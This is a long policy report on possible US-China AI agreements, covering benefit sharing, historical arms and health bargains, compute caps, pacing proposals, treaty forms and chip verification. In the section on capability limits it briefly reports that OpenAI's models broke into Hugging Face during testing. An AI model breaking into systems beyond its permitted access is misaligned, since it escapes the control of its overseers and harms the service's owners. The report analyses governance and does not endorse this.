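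O'Keefe and colleagues also base their legal argument for a windfall promise on its low expected cost. American courts usually judge a business decision by what managers could know when they made it. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005. Later that year, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that eventually brought him $5.3 billion before tax. The options were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them, and O'Keefe and colleagues think courts should treat a windfall promise the same way.

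Even if that settles whether a company can make the promise, the company may not keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that companies might use accounting tricks or refuse to pay. A company might also abandon the promise, as OpenAI did. It originally capped investors' returns and promised any excess to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues noted in early 2025 that it was planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors. It did so that October and gave the non-profit a stake of about a quarter in the company instead. The stake may prove very valuable, but the arrangement ended before anyone could see whether OpenAI would honour the original promise.

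The clause would do little to reassure Beijing, because it gives China no claim to a particular sum and the US government isn't a party to it. It could work better to help poorer countries, especially since governments spend most of their tax revenue at home. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Chinese companies would have to sign too, or American ones would complain that their competitors didn't have the same obligation.

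### Proposals for a deal between governments

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a short scenario in which an American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can do almost all the work people do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to improve AI very rapidly, and threatens war if development continues. To avoid war, the United States agrees to move slowly and lets China check that it does. China has few chips, so it accepts little monitoring in return. The United States might also give China the previous generation of American models, or a direct share of American economic growth.

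Scher and Thiergart present this as a plausible story, not a recommendation, and they cover the sharing in only one sentence. The story is still useful because the two parts of the deal support each other. Through monitoring, China could see that the United States wasn't about to gain an overwhelming advantage, and the payments would give China some of the benefit of the advantage the United States already had. Older models would also be more useful in this scenario than they are today, since the generation before a system that could do nearly all remote work would itself be very capable.

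Sharing benefits in response to a threat of war could reward the threat, and China might make another when it wanted more. American officials would find it easier to accept a deal in which China also gave something up. Justen describes one such trade, in which the United States shares narrow AI systems useful mainly for defence, and the rival stops its most dangerous development and promises not to steal American model weights. He doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop building extremely advanced AI altogether, and thinks Washington might have to share power to achieve that.

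The AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040* comes closer to power sharing. The project recommends that the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, they would otherwise reach it in 2030. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe roughly a decade of slower, more open development, partly to give governments time to spread AI's benefits. China would gain most from the openness itself, because its companies could learn American methods.

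Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would refuse to give China what the AI 2040 plan offers, which is access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. He argues that checking compliance can't solve this problem if one side finds the division of gains unacceptable.

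Friedman is right that the plan's most attractive feature for China is its least attractive one for the United States. But he treats the gains mainly as technology and position, which are hard to divide without weakening one side. Shares and AI-designed medicines could give China more from the bargain with less military disadvantage to the United States. They would not substitute for a place near the frontier if Beijing believed its survival depended on one, and whether it believes this is probably the more important question.

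### Why a promise may fail when it matters

As a made-up example, suppose the leader pays the follower 10 a year to hold back its AI programme. The follower's restraint is worth 14 a year to the leader, so the leader gains 4. The deal is meant to last ten years, but after five the leader makes a breakthrough that the follower can't match. The follower's restraint still matters, because even a weaker programme can cause an accident, but it is now worth only 6 a year. If the leader stops paying, it saves 50 over the remaining five years and loses restraint worth 30, so it comes out 20 ahead.

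The follower can anticipate this. If it thinks there is an even chance that payments will stop after year five, it expects to receive 75 in total instead of 100. To restore the expected total to 100, the leader would have to offer about 13.3 a year, leaving itself a gain of less than 1. A leader that intended to keep paying would therefore benefit from proving it.

The table shows what five safeguards would change.

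| Safeguard | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | If the leader pays 25 of the last 50 at the start, it later owes 25 for cooperation worth 30, so it has reason to continue | The follower may take the money and stop cooperating |
| Escrow | A deposit above 20 outweighs the gain from stopping | A leader that has become much richer may not mind losing 20 |
| Company shares | If profits triple after the breakthrough, shares that paid 10 a year pay 30 | Seizing the shares would now leave the leader 120 ahead instead of 20 |
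| Staged chip deliveries | The follower receives 2.5 each quarter, so a broken promise costs it no more than one quarter's cooperation without payment | The leader can still stop, and the follower can't recover the years it spent holding back |
| Domestic law | The leader has to repeal a law before it can stop paying. If this takes a year, the follower receives another 10 | The legislature that passed the law can repeal it |

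Shares gain value as the leader succeeds and don't depend on a new decision to pay each year. But their safety depends on the government that controls the register of owners. Beijing would certainly remember that the United States, European countries and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States would have reason not to seize Chinese shares, because doing so would alarm other foreign investors, but that might matter less if a breakthrough made foreign capital unnecessary.

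A large payment at the start puts the risk on the leader, while small regular payments limit what either side can lose at any one time. The two governments could combine them, with a modest advance to cover the follower's early sacrifice and quarterly payments after that. If the deal ended, China could keep using any chips it had already received as instalments.

Justen lists several other ways to make promises more credible, including treaties, outside inspectors and a record of keeping smaller commitments. He thinks all of them may fail once AI makes the leader powerful enough to break its promises with few consequences, and that a follower who expects this may refuse a deal it would otherwise like.

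The follower's best protection may be its ability to restart its programme. Justen suggests that China could halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could resume if the United States stopped paying. If, in the example, this kept the follower's restraint worth 11 to the leader after the breakthrough, the leader would keep paying 10 even without a deposit or law. But the United States would be somewhat less secure, because its rival could restart quickly.

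### Four older bargains

Governments have paid for restraint or cooperation before, with mixed results.

| Bargain | What the parties promised | What they delivered | What they disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970 | Members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and will support the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge | Research reactors, power stations, training, and projects in medicine and farming | Whether members have a right to enrich uranium, and whether suppliers restrict exports too much |
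| US purchase of Russian weapons uranium, 1993 | Russia would dilute 500 tonnes into reactor fuel over 20 years, and the United States would buy it | All 500 tonnes by 2013, for about $17 billion | Prices, and who should pay for the natural uranium in the fuel |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme. The United States would arrange two power reactors, and 500,000 tonnes of oil a year until the first was ready | A freeze of about eight years and most of the oil, often late, but no reactors | North Korea's secret work on enrichment, and American delays |
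| Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, 2011 | Countries would share virus samples. Companies that used them would help to fund the system and set aside vaccines or other supplies | Samples, regular payments from companies, and contracts for vaccine in a future pandemic | Whether companies owe anything if they use published genetic sequences instead of samples |

The US purchase of Russian uranium was the most successful example. Both sides gained from every shipment, because Russia received money it badly needed and the United States received fuel that had once been in weapons. An American company sold the fuel to power stations, so Congress didn't have to vote for most of the money each year. The two countries quarrelled over prices in the 1990s, and deliveries stopped for a time, but they changed the terms and carried on. Uranium was also easy to measure because it could be weighed.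 A promise not to train a model is much harder to measure, so an AI deal would come closer to this example if it paid for something countable, such as chips removed from use.

Ukraine's experience from the same period shows the difference between goods and assurances. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel and promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia broke its promise in 2014.

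Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea was to receive its largest reward, nuclear reactors, late in the process. The first reactor was due by about 2003, but builders didn't pour its concrete until August 2002. Republicans who disliked the deal had won control of Congress weeks after the United States and North Korea signed it, and funding delays held up the promised oil shipments. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled inspectors and left the NPT, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

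Each government could point to the other's failures. The Americans were late, but North Korea had also sought a second route to a bomb while it took the oil. Still, the freeze kept its known plutonium plants idle for eight years. An AI agreement that gained eight years might be quite valuable, provided that the slower side didn't use them to build a hidden programme. The case also shows that a president's promise is unreliable if Congress has to fund it every year.

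Article IV covers far more countries, but it doesn't specify how much help any of them should get. Its history also shows how hard it is to keep technology shared for peaceful purposes from being used for weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Supplier countries then tightened their exports, and developing countries complained that members were losing benefits the treaty had promised them. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, giving it access to civilian nuclear trade even though it still hadn't joined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* examines how governments could reward countries for taking part in similar arrangements for AI. The Indian case suggests they would also have to keep countries that stayed out from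 getting the same rewards.

The influenza framework grew out of a protest in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The World Health Organization needed the samples, which gave Indonesia bargaining power. Companies have since signed contracts promising vaccine from future production, but the contracts haven't been tested in an influenza pandemic.

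The Covid-19 pandemic gives reason to doubt promises to share computing power. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half of them. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, whose factories COVAX relied on, halted most exports when its own outbreak worsened. Governments had supported sharing in principle but put their own people first when supplies were short. They might do the same with AI if computing power were scarce, which is a reason to prefer shares and money to promises of future computing power.

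The dispute over genetic sequences resembles the invented example even more closely. A company that can make a vaccine from published sequence data no longer needs the sample, so the country that supplied the sample loses bargaining power. China could likewise lose its claim to American payments once the United States no longer needed China's restraint.

### What Washington and Beijing offer other countries

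Both governments already promise to provide AI to other countries, mostly in competition with each other. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread through ordinary markets from those that governments or companies share deliberately, and argues that US-China rivalry strongly influences who gets them.

China presents itself as the champion of developing countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 promised to support AI infrastructure in poorer countries and give them access to AI products. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing, according to Asia Times.

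In September 2026, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to AI "for good and for all", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He didn't say what share of the benefits either country should give up.

The American approach is more openly commercial. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export American AI in complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Companies propose the packages, and the government can help with loans and diplomacy. The order also aims to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, so the programme isn't a way to share AI's benefits with China. The emphasis had been more charitable under Biden, whose State Department announced a $100 million partnership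 in 2024 to expand AI access and skills in developing countries.

Poorer countries can gain from this competition by asking each side to improve its offer, but they may also become dependent on whichever side they choose. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier could require a country to use only its cloud services or forbid it to build rival models, and could then withdraw its help once the country relied on it. The open models that many Chinese companies publish carry less of this risk, because a country that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the Chinese government decides.

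Competition over customers also makes it harder for China and the United States to make a joint offer, but the two governments could adapt existing proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would buy or build AI systems for people the market serves badly, with money from member states and development programmes. If both countries paid into it, each would have some influence over it and neither could easily use it to win allies.

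The United States and China could begin with simpler forms of benefit sharing. Dennis and colleagues consider basic digital infrastructure and applications for health or farming to be low-risk, and about a third of the world's people still lack reliable internet access. The two countries could each pay for cables or clinics in the same African country without giving each other chips or code. This would do little to persuade either country to slow its AI development, but it would start to build the record of kept promises that Justen thinks larger agreements will need.

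## Agreements to slow or limit development

If China accepted a share of AI's benefits in return for restraint, the two governments would have to define what each was giving up. Proposals range from a near-total halt to a promise to discuss slowing down.

### What a limit can apply to

| Limit on | What it catches | What it misses | How progress wears it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in a training run | Very large models, before anyone trains them | Better algorithms and data, and better ways of using existing models | Steadily, as developers learn to do more with the same compute |
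| Size of chip clusters | Sites that could train a large model, whatever their owners say they are for | Many small clusters working together over the internet | At a similar rate, or suddenly if scattered training becomes practical |
| Tested capability | Dangerous abilities, whatever method produced them | Abilities that testers fail to find | Slowly, though new prompting methods can make an approved model more capable |
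| Use of AI in AI research | A loop in which each model speeds up work on the next | Progress by human researchers | Slowly, if officials can still tell which work AI is doing |
| Release | Misuse by customers, and copying by rivals | Accidents and research inside the company | Quickly, if companies do more with models they never release |

Compute is the easiest of these to count. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if a limit stayed at 10^24 operations, after two years developers could build a model within it that would have needed 9 × 10^24 at the start, and after a little over four years they could build one that would have needed 10^26.

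To keep AI systems from becoming more capable, governments would have to cut the compute limit by two-thirds every year, until it applied to ordinary people's computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about sevenfold.

Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on tested capability, which would target the danger more directly. They chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so under a capability limit a developer might discover that a model was too dangerous only after building it. Testing can also go wrong, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

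### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their paper includes a complete draft agreement in 15 articles. The agreement would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or further training an existing one with more than 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

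The ceiling of 10^24 operations is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using those models. But at the threefold rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 without breaking the limit after about a year.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to stop progress by limiting compute alone.

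Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a smaller cluster would struggle to exceed the main limit. Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

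The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add members later. The council could act only if all its members agreed, and any member could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every training run in the middle band, so a French company would need approval from both to train a medium-sized model. Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

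China would have much more power here than in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, where it couldn't block the founders. The council would also have to approve any transfer of machines for making AI chips, so the US could block shipments of Dutch machines to China, and China could block shipments to TSMC's chip factories in Arizona.

If one country suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the accused give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "protective actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

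This procedure could work against a smaller country but would probably fail against the United States or China. The draft doesn't exclude an accused government from the council's vote, so either could block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection on its territory. The other could then do little within the agreement except act alone. If that meant attacking data centres, a nuclear power's promise not to respond would be hard to believe.

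Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with a joint declaration in which both countries would promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

During 2026 the debate moved towards *pacing*, which means slowing the improvement of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to do this. The letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, included no details of how pacing would work.

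The employees' letter was one starting point for Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper that the liberal American think tank published before the September talks. It recommends that the two governments

- open an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- define what counts as a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI;
- set up a working group on pacing;
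- declare that both sides should publish research on keeping AI under control;
- have their presidents issue a joint statement about the risk of losing control.

The US and Chinese governments agreed to an incident channel and further talks in September, but they have not announced a shared definition of a threat or a working group on pacing. None of these steps would limit development by itself. The definition may be the most useful step still missing, because the two sides can't agree on when to slow down until they agree on what would justify it.

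The Center for American Progress notes that a leading AI company has said its models are already helping to automate the development of their successors. This weakens an assumption in the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which focused on training because existing models did not then seem able to do much to advance AI research. Controlling how companies use models they already have would require more intrusive monitoring.

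The Trump administration has publicly rejected a pause. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A week later House Speaker Mike Johnson also ruled out a moratorium because of competition with China, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

Bessent's objection depends on a Chinese refusal, but no equivalent public rejection by the Chinese government has come to light. In Qi's article for the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts dismiss both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China, but they were not announcing policy. China's state television was less negative in a post before the September talks. It asked Washington to separate real security threats from commercial competition, and to show that any rules would also bind American companies.

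The most specific proposals come from companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for American legislation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) lists them as risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a brake on the most powerful models. Amodei prefers to base the brake on a capability threshold rather than a cap on compute.

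Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger new model to build the next one. If each model takes six months to develop, a 90-day wait could stretch the cycle to about nine months and slow progress by up to a third. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait could stretch it to four and slow progress by up to three-quarters. The rule would therefore slow research more when it was moving dangerously fast. But a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements and claiming that no single model was much stronger than the last.

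OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by calling for flexible limits on how far AI surpasses people. A company would have to show that it could manage the risks at one level before moving to the next. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, but companies calculate this differently, so their results are hard to compare.

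Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Beyond our control* in The Business Times, Amodei called this "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also backs three bills that would tighten controls on chips and other technology. His plan would slow American companies while making it harder for China to catch up, and it gives Beijing little reason to slow down too.

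The United States might be able to slow AI development somewhat without an agreement with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American progress. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. But if the United States stopped completely and China didn't, Scher and colleagues think China's best company would catch up in about six months.

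Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the Centre for the Governance of AI reports that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, the US may respond to a larger lead by seeking a still larger one instead of slowing down.

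### A frozen gap or a common ceiling

A limit can treat both countries identically and still favour one. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. If both countries stop, China stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If both develop at half speed, China needs 14 months instead of seven to reach today's American level.

A common ceiling would let China catch up. If the two countries set it three months of progress above the best American model, the United States would reach it in three months and China in ten, and the gap would close while the United States waited. Washington would therefore prefer to freeze the gap, while Beijing would prefer the ceiling.

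The gap between American and Chinese models affects how much each country would give up in an agreement, and estimates of it vary. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models may now be nine months behind, up from three to six in September, as Washington restricts chip rentals and American companies guard against distillation. With a wider gap, the United States would give up more under a shared limit on capabilities, and China would find a freeze harder to accept.

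The November 2025 draft combines the two approaches. All countries would face the same ceiling on new models, but each would keep the models and chips it already had. Scher and colleagues say the agreement would give up the American lead, presumably because the United States could no longer extend it. A Chinese negotiator might object that the ceiling is below the best models in both countries, so China could never train models to match the American ones.

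The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an early example of an agreement that froze a gap between rivals. It allowed Japan only three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers resented this. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

A limit on AI development that rose in steps could benefit both countries. The United States would reach each new limit first and profit from its lead for a while, and the limit would rise again once China caught up. But China could then delay American progress by deliberately advancing slowly. Raising the limit on fixed dates would prevent this, but China would have no assurance of catching up.

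### How a limit ends

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when governments should loosen or end a cap on training compute. Finke reviewed major agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none sets criteria for ending the agreement once it has succeeded. The agreements mainly describe how a dissatisfied member can leave.

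Finke judges seven possible conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that it has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom a condition leaves governments and whether earlier agreements have used it successfully.

| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
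|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition the members specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

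Finke treats accuracy as the most important criterion, and only progress in preparing for the risks scores highly on it. But nobody has defined how much progress is enough. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the test to the public. Officials who had relied on the first result would have loosened the limit too soon.

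The medium accuracy rating for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke acknowledges that a period without incidents under the limit might be weak evidence of what would happen without it, and that someone who wanted the limit to continue could deliberately cause an incident.

Finke recommends that the limit start immediately and last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening it. If members couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. This approach follows the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on cuts. Any member could also leave at four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built large AI data centre took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch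 up.

This approach suits governments that agree AI is dangerous but don't know what would make it safe. But a government that wants the limit to end can refuse to agree on conditions and then refuse to extend it. Companies that expected this could stockpile chips before the fifth year.

Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Their limit has no end date and might last decades, until researchers had a years-long record of solving AI safety problems. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to do this once it had decided that the agreement no longer served its interests.

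### Treaty, executive agreement or political commitment

An American president can make an agreement with China in several legal forms.

| Form | Approval needed in Washington | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | New START nuclear treaty | The two presidents signed it in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. The main limits expired in 2026 |
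| Executive agreement with Congress | A majority in each house | SALT I agreement on missile launchers | President Nixon signed it in May 1972, and it took effect in October |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | None, if the president already has the necessary powers | Paris climate agreement | The United States joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and then left again |
| Political commitment | None | Iran nuclear deal | Governments agreed to it in July 2015, and President Trump abandoned it in May 2018 |

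A treaty would give China the clearest sign of broad American support, because it would almost certainly need votes from both parties. Ratification could take years. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but didn't ratify it until 1997. If AI advanced at its usual rate in the meantime, negotiators might have to revise a compute limit before the Senate voted on it. A political commitment could start immediately, but the next president could quickly drop it.

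A limit also has to bind companies. If Trump and Xi agreed to cap training runs, Trump would need authority under American law to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from exceeding the cap. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the chemical weapons rules to American companies, and an AI limit would probably need something similar. Amodei's proposal to let the government halt dangerous development would also make a deal with China easier to carry out. A 1961 American law generally requires Congress to approve agreements that significantly limit the country's armaments, but it is unclear whether this would cover commercial AI.

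China can usually approve an agreement faster than the United States, because the Standing Committee of its legislature, which ratifies important treaties, follows the Communist Party's leaders. But Washington can learn little from a quick approval about whether those leaders will keep their promise.

A US president can end even a treaty that the Senate has approved. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states, but he didn't accuse Russia of cheating.

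The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. Trump did not ask the Senate to approve the withdrawal, and neither did George W. Bush when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

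Both treaties lasted about 30 years, so a president's power to withdraw doesn't make a treaty worthless. But in each case, countries outside the treaty gave the United States a reason to withdraw, and an AI limit that covered only the United States and China could face that problem much sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

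The six months' notice required to leave the ABM Treaty was also more useful to Russia than the same notice would be to a country in an AI agreement. The United States still needed years after withdrawing to build even a limited missile defence. A country leaving an agreement to limit AI could prepare its chips and data during the notice period and begin a large training run the day the period ended.

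## Verification

A government could also start a forbidden training run without leaving the agreement. Verification exists mainly to catch this. It doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier worked example of a race, even a 40% chance of detection could make cheating not worth the risk.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres. They would count the chips, locate them, check what they are being used for, and search for undeclared sites.

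### The size of a hidden training run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a government tries to complete one secretly in 100 days. That is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs

10^26 ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second

If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice, the run needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, they draw about 40 megawatts (MW), about as much as 30,000 American homes.

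| Size of run | Completed in 100 days | Completed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 7,900 chips, 11 MW |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 chips, 4 MW | 790 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 10^24 operations | 290 chips, 0.4 MW | 79 chips, 0.11 MW |

If the limit is ten times lower, a project that breaks it can be ten times smaller, and a government can shrink it further by running it for longer. Faster chips also reduce the size needed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives figures for 16 H100s that imply about 10^15 useful operations per second from each chip, which would cut every number in the table by 60%.

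The strictest limits are the hardest to police because smaller training runs need less hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a threshold, set between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. A 100-day run at the top of that range needs about 290,000 chips and 400 MW, while the hardware for one at the bottom would fit in a few shipping containers.

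Each method of checking reveals something different and puts different secrets at risk.

| Method | What it shows | What it could expose | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply records | How many chips a factory made and who bought them | Customers and orders | Largely, but documents are easy to forge |
| Inspectors | How many chips are in a building | Anything a visitor can see | Yes, but it is slow and expensive |
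| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a working chip is | Very little | As a prototype |
| Network monitoring and re-run samples | Whether declared work is genuine | Code, data and weights, if security fails | As small pilots |
| Power meters in data centres | How hard the chips are working | Patterns of activity | The meters do, but the analysis needs research |
| Functions built into chips | What a chip is running | Potentially everything it handles | Some do, but not against a determined state |
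| Satellite images | Large sites with heavy cooling | Little that isn't already visible | Yes, above about 10 MW |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret plans and projects | Whatever staff know | Yes, but how well is uncertain |

### Counting the chips

AI chips are easier to count than most military technology because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors at a small number of factories could record each new chip and track it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that governments halt production at any factory whose output inspectors can't track.

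Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that after further tracing, about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. The 100-day run described above would need less than 3% of those missing chips.

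The two governments would also start with different information, and neither could complete a count of AI chips without the other's help. Only Washington can ask Nvidia for sales records, but it would need Chinese factory records to count China's own chips, which already make up a large share of the Chinese market.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could pick chips at random and trace each one through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. It rates the method's effectiveness as low. Nvidia's few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world, and a chip can change hands several times before anyone switches it on.

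### Finding out where they are

The simplest way to confirm a chip's location is to visit it and check the serial number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors also have to make sure the equipment is real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme involved fooling inspectors with non-working replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the machines work. Inspectors can also verify a working AI chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it, which is harder to fake than a label.

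Live video is cheaper than a visit but easier to manipulate, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage. Another option is to choose a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it in for inspection. This would cause little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips. But Avellar and Grunewald designed this method for American export controls, and American embassies would receive the chips. A Chinese operator might not want to reinstall a chip that American officials had held for several days, so an agreement between the two countries would need either a neutral inspection site or a new chip to replace each one inspected.

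A trusted server can also check a chip's location remotely. It sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must have come from within about 500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved, because the network may have been busy.

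Developers have tested a basic location check on H100s, and Nvidia is building its own version for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check.

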